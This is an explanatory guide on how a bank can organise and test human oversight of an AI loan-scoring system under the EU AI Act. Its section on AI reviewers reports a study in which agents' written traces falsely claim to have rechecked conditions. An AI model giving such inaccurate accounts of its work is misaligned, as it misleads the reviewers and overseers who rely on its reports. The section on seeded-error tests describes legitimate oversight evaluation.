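They wanted a clear idea of their role, insight into the AI's abilities and reasoning, a way to contribute something meaningful, and contact with other overseers and with the AI. The screens they designed on paper highlighted the parts of an answer that had decided the mark, and sorted tests so that people could start with those the AI was least confident about. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and another drew the AI as a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues caution that a human-like or animal-like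 AI could encourage people to rely on it too much.

Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the whole task, hoping to stop people from marking everything again. The bank should not copy this for refusals, because an officer who has to approve every refusal needs to judge each application individually. The design does suit the analyst who looks for patterns across hundreds of decisions and could easily spend a day rereading single files, so the officer and the analyst need different screens.

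Sorting by confidence would also leave mistakes the system made with high confidence, such as a misread income, near the bottom. Faas and colleagues derived twelve design considerations from the workshops and from a theory of job design. Their study is better evidence of what makes oversight tolerable than of what makes it accurate, because they did not test whether any of the paper screens helped people catch more errors.

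Before the system goes live, the bank should have its own officers work through realistic applications on the screen. AESIA already expects deployers to run acceptance tests. Once the system is in use, workarounds such as keeping a second window open, printing the documents or ringing the archive show that the screen is bad. It is more worrying if officers approve most refusals without opening the payslip.

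### Time and attention

The provider can set a caseload limit in the instructions. It can also let the overseer slow the system down, which Sterz and colleagues list among useful design features. The bank has to provide enough officers and design the job so that they can stay attentive for a whole day. Some participants in the marking study felt bored, tired or useless after a 20-minute task. A loan officer does the equivalent for 7.5 hours, so it makes sense to alternate reviews with other work, such as calls to applicants.

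Average review times can hide a shortage. An officer who spends one minute on each of 100 applications and 29 minutes on each of 12 others averages the planned four minutes. This might be sensible if the 12 were the difficult cases. To find out, the bank has to check which applications got one minute and whether they include refusals with a known weak spot.

Conscientious staff can also hide a staff shortage by working outside their normal hours. Some participants in the marking study were willing to finish the task in their free time or at weekends because they felt responsible for any mistakes. If the bank's records show approvals at nine in the evening, the bank has too few officers, even if the queue is empty every morning.

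Other people under pressure have AI do the work for them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An overloaded loan officer could likewise paste an application into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The bank would then have a plausible written reason for every decision, even though no person had judged the applications.

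### When managers discourage overrides

An officer who has an override button and a written right to use it may still have good reasons not to. Suppose the bank sets a target of 112 applications a day, which is what an officer can review at four minutes each. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it takes a form and a call to the manager, 15 minutes in all. An officer who overrides five recommendations spends 75 minutes doing so, and therefore reviews about 19 fewer applications and ends the day at 93. The officer is allowed to disagree, but doing so makes them appear in the weekly figures as the slowest worker on the team.

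Sterz and colleagues note that people may avoid overriding a system if they know they will have to file a report. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance. Both pressures weaken the overseer's intention to intervene, but the overseer can still change the outcome. It is worse if a manager routinely reverses overrides. Sterz and colleagues use the term *pseudo-option* for a choice that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default.

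The bank can fix the form by asking for a short reason for every refusal, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. It can also leave the time spent on overrides out of the target. The provider can make the two choices equally quick on screen. These changes don't address a manager who reverses overrides, so the bank also needs a rule that nobody may change an officer's decision without reading the application and recording why.

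Officers can also have a reason to override in only one direction. Officers who earn commission on loans gain by overturning refusals and lose by overturning approvals. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking. Sympathy can have the same effect. One participant in the marking study felt bad about taking points away from students, and a loan officer may feel the same about refusing a loan that the system has recommended.

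A low override rate proves little, because a good system gives officers few reasons to disagree. Comparing rates is more informative. The bank should worry if overrides drop in the last week of the month, when targets are due, or if one manager's team overrides far less than another team with similar applications. It should also worry if an officer notes doubt about a refusal but then confirms the refusal. Someone other than the line manager should ask the officers why.

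Officers in this position arguably lack the support that Article 26 requires, even if their job description gives them full authority. There is also some evidence that people see their role differently when they have no real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment about the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. The experiment measured how participants felt, so it does not establish that such people miss more errors. Still, an officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to study the file.

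The bank may still be tempted to blame that officer when a wrongful refusal is discovered. Sterz and colleagues argue that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers' or organisations' failures. Before disciplining anyone, the bank should check whether the officer had the time, the documents and the freedom to decide otherwise.

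### Stopping the loan system

Overriding individual outputs is not enough when the system as a whole goes wrong. Suppose an officer notices, the morning after a model update, that the system is recommending refusal for every applicant paid in Swiss francs. AESIA holds that a system must have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, however much autonomy it has, and that the organisation should have a business continuity plan to restore the service. The software company supplies the mechanism, and the bank has to draw up the plan.

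Any loan officer should be able to put the system on hold without asking a manager. A hold stops new recommendations and prevents the bank's own software from sending letters and payments. Applications arrive at about 80 an hour, so a mistaken 15-minute hold slightly delays about 20 people, whereas a fault that nobody stops could affect up to 20 refusals an hour. A duty manager then decides whether to lift the hold or keep the system off, and the hold stays in place if the manager does not respond. Restarting needs more caution because the people facing the backlog will be eager to switch the system back on. The head of consumer lending should approve a restart only after the analyst has found the cause and tested the repair.

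What happens to an application depends on how far it has got.

| Stage when the hold begins | What the bank does |
|---|---|
| The system has not assessed it | Sends it to staff for manual assessment |
| A recommendation is waiting for an officer | Hides the recommendation and has an officer assess the documents afresh |
| An officer has decided, but no letter or payment has gone out | Keeps it back until a second officer has checked whether the fault affected it |
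| The letter or payment has gone out | Lists it for re-examination, corrects wrong refusals and informs the applicants |

The most dangerous failure is a partial shutdown, in which the model is off but the letter software still runs. If that software treats a missing score as zero, pressing the stop button causes mass refusals. A restart can also cause trouble, for instance if the system works through its old queue and issues second decisions on applications staff have already settled.

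In the manual fallback, each application takes half an hour, so six officers can assess only 90 of the 600 that arrive each day. A two-day stop leaves a backlog of 1,020. Once the system is back, reviewing new applications takes 40 of the officers' 45 hours a day, which leaves time for 75 from the backlog. Clearing it would take almost 14 working days. The bank should therefore decide in advance which other staff it can call on, which applications go first and what it will tell people who are waiting. Without such a plan, managers will have a strong incentive not to stop the system.

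The bank can sometimes stop part of the system and leave the rest running. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical lead suspends the AI for the affected conditions, informs the digital health team and reports the problem to the vendor. The bank could do the same for applicants paid in foreign currency, but its six officers have spare time to assess only about 11 applications a day by hand while reviewing the rest as usual.

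#### Rehearsing and timing the stop

The stop has to take effect before the intervention window closes. Suppose refusal letters go out every hour on the hour, and an officer notices a problem at 10:20. If the officer needs 25 minutes to reach a manager and the software company's helpdesk needs another 30 to switch off the system, the stop comes at 11:15, after the 11:00 letters have gone out. With a hold button, the officer could have stopped those letters at 10:21.

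The bank should first rehearse on a test copy of the system, with invented applications at each of the four stages in the table. Staff trigger the hold and record how long it takes for the last recommendation to appear, for the last letter to leave and for an officer to make the first manual decision. The rehearsal fails if any letter leaves after the hold, or if an invented application disappears or ends up as a refusal. The bank should then run a short live rehearsal at a quiet hour, because a test copy may not include every connected program.

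Later rehearsals should test harder conditions. The bank could hold one unannounced while the usual duty manager is away, to see whether an ordinary officer knows what to do. It should also repeat the rehearsal after any change to the letter or payment software, since such a change can break the stop procedure even if the AI system is unchanged. A morning of purely manual work would show whether half an hour per application is realistic. If each one takes 45 minutes, the six officers can handle only 60 a day.

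### Who writes which documents

AESIA's guide lists 32 documents that can help demonstrate human oversight. It assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and one to both.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data, technical documentation, records, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Eight sets of manuals on how the system meets the requirements | Eight documents on what the deployer's use requires |
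| Interface | Eight manuals, one for monitoring each of these subjects | None |
| Governance | The arrangements during development | The arrangements during use |
| Remote biometric identification | One shared document | The same shared document |
| Seeded errors for tests and training | Manuals for the function | None |
| Level of autonomy | Manuals for the mechanisms | The level chosen, and the procedure that goes with it |
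| Stop | Manuals for the mechanism or procedure | None |

The division depends on the deployer telling the provider what to build. A bank that buys a finished product has less say, but it can still write its eight requirement documents before choosing a supplier and use them to compare products.

The list is strongest on plans and manuals. The deployer's governance document should include a training plan, but no item covers training results, the continuity plan or rehearsals of the stop procedure. A bank could have every document on the list without knowing whether its officers passed the assessment or whether its stop button works. The bank should add training results, rehearsal times and a record of what it repaired after each rehearsal.

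The Act itself requires one more document from the bank, an assessment of the credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, deployers of such systems must complete this assessment before they first use the system, and must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment must describe how the deployer carries out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints, so the stop procedure belongs in it. The bank must also keep the description up to date. If it cuts its team from six officers to four, for example, it should revise the assessment.

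## What experiments show about people checking AI output

Loan officers with enough time, the right documents and full authority to override may still approve wrong recommendations. Psychologists first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it among users of hospital decision software, according to the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer overlooks a forged payslip that the system did not flag. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine against the evidence, as when an officer confirms a refusal although the payslips show ample income.

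People also reject good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. An officer who overrode every recommendation would catch every error but also reject every correct recommendation, so their review would be useless.

People who struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is tend to discount its accurate recommendations and rely on its inaccurate ones. Researchers have documented both problems since at least the 1990s. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites a series of studies in which people had this difficulty, including experiments that Green and Chen published in 2019.

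### When the AI is wrong and the reader is an expert

In a randomised crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 knee MRI scans twice for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. The order was random, and the two rounds were two weeks apart. The researchers could therefore compare each clinician's answers on each scan with and without the AI.

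With the AI's help, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. But they still made 290 mistakes when using it. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI was wrong and the same clinician had given the right diagnosis without it. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of a small number of errors, and the AI corrected 833 wrong diagnoses in the same round. The figure probably also overstates the bias. In about 0.8% of all readings, the clinician changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one even though the AI was wrong. Clinicians evidently change their minds between two readings for reasons other than the AI, so some of the 132 changes would probably have happened without it.

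Splitting the readings by whether the AI was right shows more clearly what happened.

| AI's diagnosis | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| Wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |

Human overseers are meant to catch errors like those in the bottom row, where the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Clinicians got about a third of these cases wrong when they could see the AI's diagnosis, and less than a quarter when they could not.

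Expertise gave some protection, but the AI still misled each knee specialist 1.6 times on average, compared with 4.5 times for each general orthopaedic clinician. The generalists also sped up the most, from 16 to 9 seconds per scan, while the specialists' time barely changed. If newer officers suddenly review much faster after the system arrives, the bank should check whether they are still reading the documents.

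The effect can be far larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

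The 45.5% in the mammogram study is unrelated to the 45.5% in the knee study. The mammogram figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, whereas the knee figures compare wrong suggestions with no suggestion, which isolates the AI's influence better. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may also have made the radiologists more trusting. A loan officer who has just seen months of good recommendations is in a similar position.

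### Lending and hiring with a biased system

The experiment closest to the bank's situation comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire.

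The applicants were real people who had earlier done two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a small sum from a lender, saw it triple, and decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality, and a "fair" AI, which did not. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Those with the generic AI learned beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

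The warning did not make the professionals more cautious. They followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The generic AI also biased their choices against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

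Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored both systems. Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

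People can thus reject many recommendations and still reproduce the system's bias in their decisions overall. At the bank, an override rate of 40% would look like active oversight, but the officers could be overriding for reasons unrelated to the bias. Only the analyst who compares refusal rates across groups would notice that the bias remained.

Nobody had asked the professionals to look for discrimination, and they earned money by picking profitable applicants, so they were not acting as overseers in the full sense. Many lenders have the same incentive. In later interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy research team, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

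### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' *g*:

g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

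with a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means that the combination's average lies half a standard deviation above the comparison's.

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, such as granting or refusing a loan, this gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

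The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). Where the AI did better, the two together performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same screen and equally accurate AI for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. People classified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

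If the loan system predicts repayment better than the officers do, officers who second-guess it using the same figures will probably make the decisions worse on average. They are more likely to improve them when they have information the system lacks, for instance because they have called the employer or seen that a payslip amount of €2,400 was entered in the system as €240.

Oversight also has purposes other than improving average accuracy. Suppose the system is wrong on 30 of the 600 daily applications. The officers catch 20 of these errors but wrongly overturn 25 correct recommendations, so the number of mistakes rises from 30 to 35. The bank might still prefer this result if the 20 errors were discriminatory refusals and the 25 were small loans granted to slightly risky borrowers. The result would be hard to defend if the officers had refused 25 good applicants.

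Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI, but experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and analyse these experiments for *AutoAnalysis* (2026), and the October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they call a sanity check.

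### Which remedies work

The evidence on whether explanations help people check AI output is discouraging. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, although an officer who knows why the system recommends a refusal might be expected to spot a bad reason. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

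A randomised study of hospital clinicians across 13 US states tested whether explanations could limit the harm from deliberately biased AI. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers wanted to check a suggestion from regulators that they could. JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) found that the biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and that pictures explaining its output did not reduce the loss.

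*AutoAnalysis* found that people gained more from generative AI when it explained itself, which seems to contradict this, but it measured those gains against people working alone. If explanations only make people accept more of the AI's recommendations, their scores will rise wherever the AI is better than they are, even if they catch no more of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. For the loan officers, seeing the source document beside each figure would probably help more than reading a paragraph of reasons.

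#### Deciding first, and dividing the work

Another approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by having them give their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Buçinca and colleagues found that these measures reduce over-reliance, but that people like them less than easier screens. A provider that chooses its screen by customer satisfaction may therefore drop the version that works better.

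Deciding first also takes a lot of staff time. At half an hour per application, assessing all 150 daily refusals without the system would take 75 hours a day, the work of ten officers. The bank could instead have officers answer one narrow question before they see the system's figure, such as what monthly income the applicant's payslips show. This takes a minute or two and would expose the missing zero.

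Some evidence supports dividing the work in this way. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. When people saw the AI's leading answers, they did much better on the questions it got right but no better on those it got wrong, and they adopted wrong answers more often than not. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* also finds better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies.

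#### Withholding the output

The bank could also hide recommendations that are likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated what would have happened if clinicians had not seen the AI's diagnosis on the 16 scans where its score fell in a risky middle range. Misled diagnoses would have dropped by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, but 27 of the 833 corrections would have been lost. Total mistakes would have fallen by 8.6%, from 290 to 265.

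No clinician worked this way. The researchers replaced the clinicians' answers on those 16 scans with the answers the same clinicians had given without AI, and they had used the same data to find the risky range. A range chosen to fit one set of scans will usually work less well on another set. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) explore a related method in which a separate model selects which predictions to withhold. They are concerned that clinicians may rely on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

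At the bank, the system would show no recommendation for applicants with two employers, for example, and an officer would assess them from the documents. Eleven such applications a day would use up the six officers' spare time. Withholding recommendations also does not prevent errors the system makes with high confidence, and the misread income might well be one of these.

#### Feedback, workload and second readers

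The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend feedback, but their experiment did not test it. Feedback is difficult in lending because a bank takes months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The bank can give quicker feedback on facts, for instance by telling a loan officer that an income they approved yesterday did not match the payslip.

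*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists workload, tiredness, task complexity and screen design among the factors that psychologists connect with automation bias. This supports limiting the number of applications the bank gives each officer, but it does not establish what the limit should be.

A second reader adds less protection when both readers miss the same errors, as they tend to do. If each officer missed one wrong recommendation in three, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in nine. In the knee experiment, however, the 16 risky scans made up 8% of the total and accounted for about 42% of the misled diagnoses, so a second clinician would often have been misled by the same scans. A second officer who also sees that a colleague has approved the refusal has one more reason to agree. The bank will therefore get more from a second reader who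 sees neither the recommendation nor the first officer's decision, and it should reserve this check for refusals with a known weak spot.

### Using another AI as the reviewer

The bank could have a second AI check the first one's recommendations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to a *procedural trace*, a written account of the steps the first AI supposedly took. Many AI agents now supply a trace with their answer, but it may not match what the AI did.

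Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task set several conditions, such as a low price and good service, and supplied customer reviews. Half of the recommendations broke one condition, and the reviews always included one that showed this. The researchers gave some recommendations no reasoning trace, some a short summary, and some a detailed walk through each condition. The most elaborate trace also included an assurance that the AI had rechecked the condition in question. This assurance was false whenever the recommendation broke that condition.

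Despite the assurance, the reviewers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail and nearly always named the right fault. But they also wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they had no trace and the evidence did not name the restaurant it described. This rose to 60% with the most elaborate trace.

Some of the wrongful rejections came from missing restaurant names. In about 60% of them, the reviewer's stated reason was that it could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Once the researchers labelled each review, that reason disappeared and wrongful rejections fell, but in three of the models they still rose as the trace became more detailed.

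| Reviewer | Unlabelled evidence: no trace → most elaborate trace | Labelled evidence: no trace → most elaborate trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two reviewers, both Claude models from Anthropic, changed little. With unlabelled evidence, their wrongful rejections rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but the researchers found no clear trend with either kind of evidence. Qwen was almost as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one, so the bank could not use its confidence to filter out false alarms.

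False alarms take up staff time. Suppose the bank used an AI reviewer to choose which of the 600 recommendations officers read, and 570 of them were correct. At the rates above, the reviewer would flag 222 correct recommendations if given no trace and 342 if given an elaborate one. Officers would need eight hours to check the extra 120 at four minutes each. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the elaborate trace is worth having only if a missed error costs about 15 times as much as a false alarm.

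The near-perfect detection of errors is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewer always had the evidence needed to find them. The experiment did not test hidden errors, such as a forged payslip that looks genuine. It also had no human reviewers, so it does not show whether people would react to the traces in the same way.

Even an excellent AI reviewer could not take over the officer's role. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) can oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to such people. The AI reviewer can still support the officer. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity but expressly allow for technical help such as automated warnings. The AI reviewer might flag every application in which the income on the payslip differs from the income the system used, and leave the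 decision to the officer.

If officers read only the applications the reviewer flags, however, the errors it misses reach applicants before any human has seen them. Officers can also rely too much on the reviewer's approvals, which are themselves AI output. An officer who sees that two systems agree may feel there is nothing left to check, although two systems built on the same supplier's model could easily misread the same table. The bank should therefore also have officers read some of the unflagged applications, without telling them which ones the reviewer has passed.

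### From the laboratory to the loan desk

These percentages can't be applied directly to the bank, because researchers plant many errors so that they have enough to count. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on brain scans, and half of the cases contained at least one false finding by the AI. A loan officer might see one wrong recommendation in 50. With less reason to stay suspicious, the officer might miss a larger share of the errors than people do in experiments.

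Other differences between these experiments and real work could make real work safer. The clinicians in the knee study could not examine a patient and were not accountable for a wrong diagnosis. A loan officer can call the applicant, ask a colleague or return to a difficult file later, and may have to explain the decision. Many participants in the 2024 meta-analysis were students or paid online workers, and the update finds that online workers benefit less from AI than others do.

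Experiments are also short. *AutoAnalysis* states that its estimates do not establish what happens to learning or skill over the long term. An afternoon's test cannot show whether a loan officer who reviews recommendations for three years will become expert at spotting the system's weaknesses or forget how to assess a loan.

Results also vary widely from one experiment to the next. In the 2024 meta-analysis, about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. An average across experiments on hotel reviews, birds and X-rays is therefore weak evidence about any one workplace.

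Doctors, bankers and recruiters in the experiments all let wrong or biased output affect their decisions, including people with years of experience, and explanations did not reliably prevent it. This is still enough reason not to assume that the bank's officers are an exception, but it doesn't show whether they would catch 30% or 80% of the system's errors, which the bank has to measure itself.

### Awareness is not the same as absence

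Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14(4)(b) calls for awareness of automation bias but does not directly require anyone to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which the software company could meet with a paragraph in the manual.

The knee experiment shows that warning people about an AI's mistakes might achieve little. Before the test, the researchers told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely, especially when its confidence was low. A coloured bar on the screen marked doubtful diagnoses. The AI still misled them most often in a range where its stated confidence was only 25%. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them. They knew that it made mistakes but thought the mistakes were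 obvious.

The experiment had no group without a warning, so the warning may have helped somewhat. But people who have heard about automation bias can evidently still show it without noticing. Signed statements from loan officers that they understand the bias would be poor evidence that they resist it.

Laux and Ruschemeier interpret Article 14 more strictly. Because it requires effective oversight, they think providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely and check whether these work. They also note that the Act gives the awareness duty to the provider, although the bank controls workload, working conditions and much of the training. They think Article 26 can plausibly be read as giving the bank a matching duty for whatever it controls. Courts don't have to accept this reading, but the bank would be unwise to assume it has no such duty.

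Either duty would be difficult to enforce. One wrongly confirmed refusal does not prove automation bias, because the officer might have refused the loan without the system too. Showing a pattern requires many decisions, and a way to know which of them were right. That is easy to determine when the error is a mistyped income, but it may not be when the question is fairness, because the provider's numerical threshold, the bank's own judgement and discrimination law can each lead to a different answer.

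Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider trying hard to counter automation bias might encourage overseers to doubt everything, so that they overrule good output. The lending experiment suggests this danger is real, since the professionals in it already overrode a fair system to suit their own preferences. The Act names automation bias, but not algorithm aversion or any other bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements could develop with the evidence.

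### Green's case against oversight policies

Green draws a much harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence, arguing that people mostly cannot recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of algorithms in government, mostly from Europe and North America. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, required human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people recognising the algorithm's errors.

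On this view, an ineffective oversight rule is harmful because it makes a flawed system acceptable. Green's examples include the supreme courts of two US states, Indiana and Wisconsin, which allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing as long as the judges decided how much weight to give them. A Pennsylvania county defending its tool for predicting child neglect claimed that the tool had few if any unintended harmful effects because staff were willing to use their own discretion. In each case, the court or county answered an objection to the algorithm by pointing to human discretion, although the evidence that people correct such algorithms was poor.

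Green adds that the policies reduce the accountability of vendors and policymakers. The maker of COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, acknowledges that the tool can make mistakes and encourages staff to override it where appropriate. If a bad score then leads to a bad decision, the person who failed to override it is the easiest to blame. At the bank, the software company could likewise say that its system only recommends, and the managers could say that every officer was free to disagree, leaving the officer to explain a refusal that took four minutes.

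Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight fails easily, can add biases of its own and may sometimes be beyond human ability, but they argue that it can be designed and evaluated like other safety measures. They distinguish three levels of success. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either alone.

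The meta-analyses are mainly evidence against synergy, the most demanding of these. They do not rule out an officer who is worse than the system on average but reliably catches one dangerous type of error, or who takes over when the system stops. The knee clinicians did achieve synergy, although they were reading ordinary scans on an ordinary screen. They reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases where the AI was wrong.

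This reply is convincing only where somebody has done the evaluation. Green's criticism applies in full to a bank that appoints six officers, never checks what they catch and cites them as its safeguard. The criticism is much weaker if the bank can show that the officers catch a large share of the errors that matter, and if it changes or withdraws the system when they do not.

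## Testing whether a team of overseers catches errors

The bank can check its overseers with a checklist or an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance tests to fall between the two. Their sample checklist items come directly from Article 14: the overseer has been made aware of the tendency to trust AI output too much, the overseer has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. An auditor could tick all three at the bank even if its officers approved every refusal based on a misread income.

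In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the errors properly. This measures how effective the oversight is, but it costs far more. The organisation needs people who can design and interpret such a study, and the result may not apply in other settings. A result from loan officers with four minutes per application is weak evidence of how recruiters would perform, or how the same officers would perform with two minutes.

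Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when the checklist gives an unclear result. They tried out neither approach in their short position paper. Ineffective oversight can pass every item on the checklist, and because that result is clear, their rule would not call for a test. The bank should use the checklist for facts that someone can look up, such as whether an override reaches the letter software, and test the officers whatever the checklist result.

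They also worry that without concrete standards a company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The bank can guard against this by writing down its method and pass mark before the test. Similarly, in *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects organisations to document a test plan with the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and accepted tolerance.

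### Preparing the test

The bank starts with the errors that would do the most harm. Its list might include an income with a missing zero, an overlooked second job, and a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The bank can look for more in applicants' complaints and officers' reasons for overrides. Each error needs a correct answer that an officer could find on the screen in the time available. If the only proof is in an archive that officers cannot open, missing the error shows a fault in the screen.

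Next the bank builds the test cases, preferably from old applications whose facts staff have already verified, with names and other identifying details changed. Officers should see them on the normal screen, with the usual documents and four minutes each. Altered files are easy to recognise if their payslips all have round figures or come from the same three employers, so a colleague outside the team should try to pick them out before the test. If the colleague does better than chance, the bank has to rework the files.

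The bank then puts *seeded errors* (deliberate mistakes) into some of the recommendations. Suppose it uses 300 files, 240 with correct recommendations and 60 with a seeded error, 20 of each type. Each of the six officers reads 50 files, ten of them with an error, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. Only one person outside the team knows which files contain errors. The officers may be told that the bank runs such tests, but not how many errors to expect, because an officer who knows there are ten will stop looking after finding ten.

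It also helps to give officers some files without a recommendation. If they find the missing zero in 85% of those files, but in only 70% when the system recommends refusal, the recommendation is misleading them, and training them to read payslips will not help much. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a related check in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Where time allows, operators record their own decision before they see the system's, which makes automation bias easier to detect.

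### AESIA's "forced error" mode

AESIA's guide calls its version of this method "forced error". The provider builds a function that makes the system deliberately produce some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before release, and again later as a training exercise, then analyses how people responded. In the family-aid example, the system proposes an amount that does not match the family's income and needs. The official has to recognise this, mark the proposal as wrong and state the right range.

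Catching an error means noticing it, which is a stricter standard than pressing the reject button. An officer might have a vague good feeling about the employer of the applicant whose income is missing a zero, and overturn the refusal for that reason without noticing the income. The bank should count such cases separately, since the officer would probably miss the same error in the next file.

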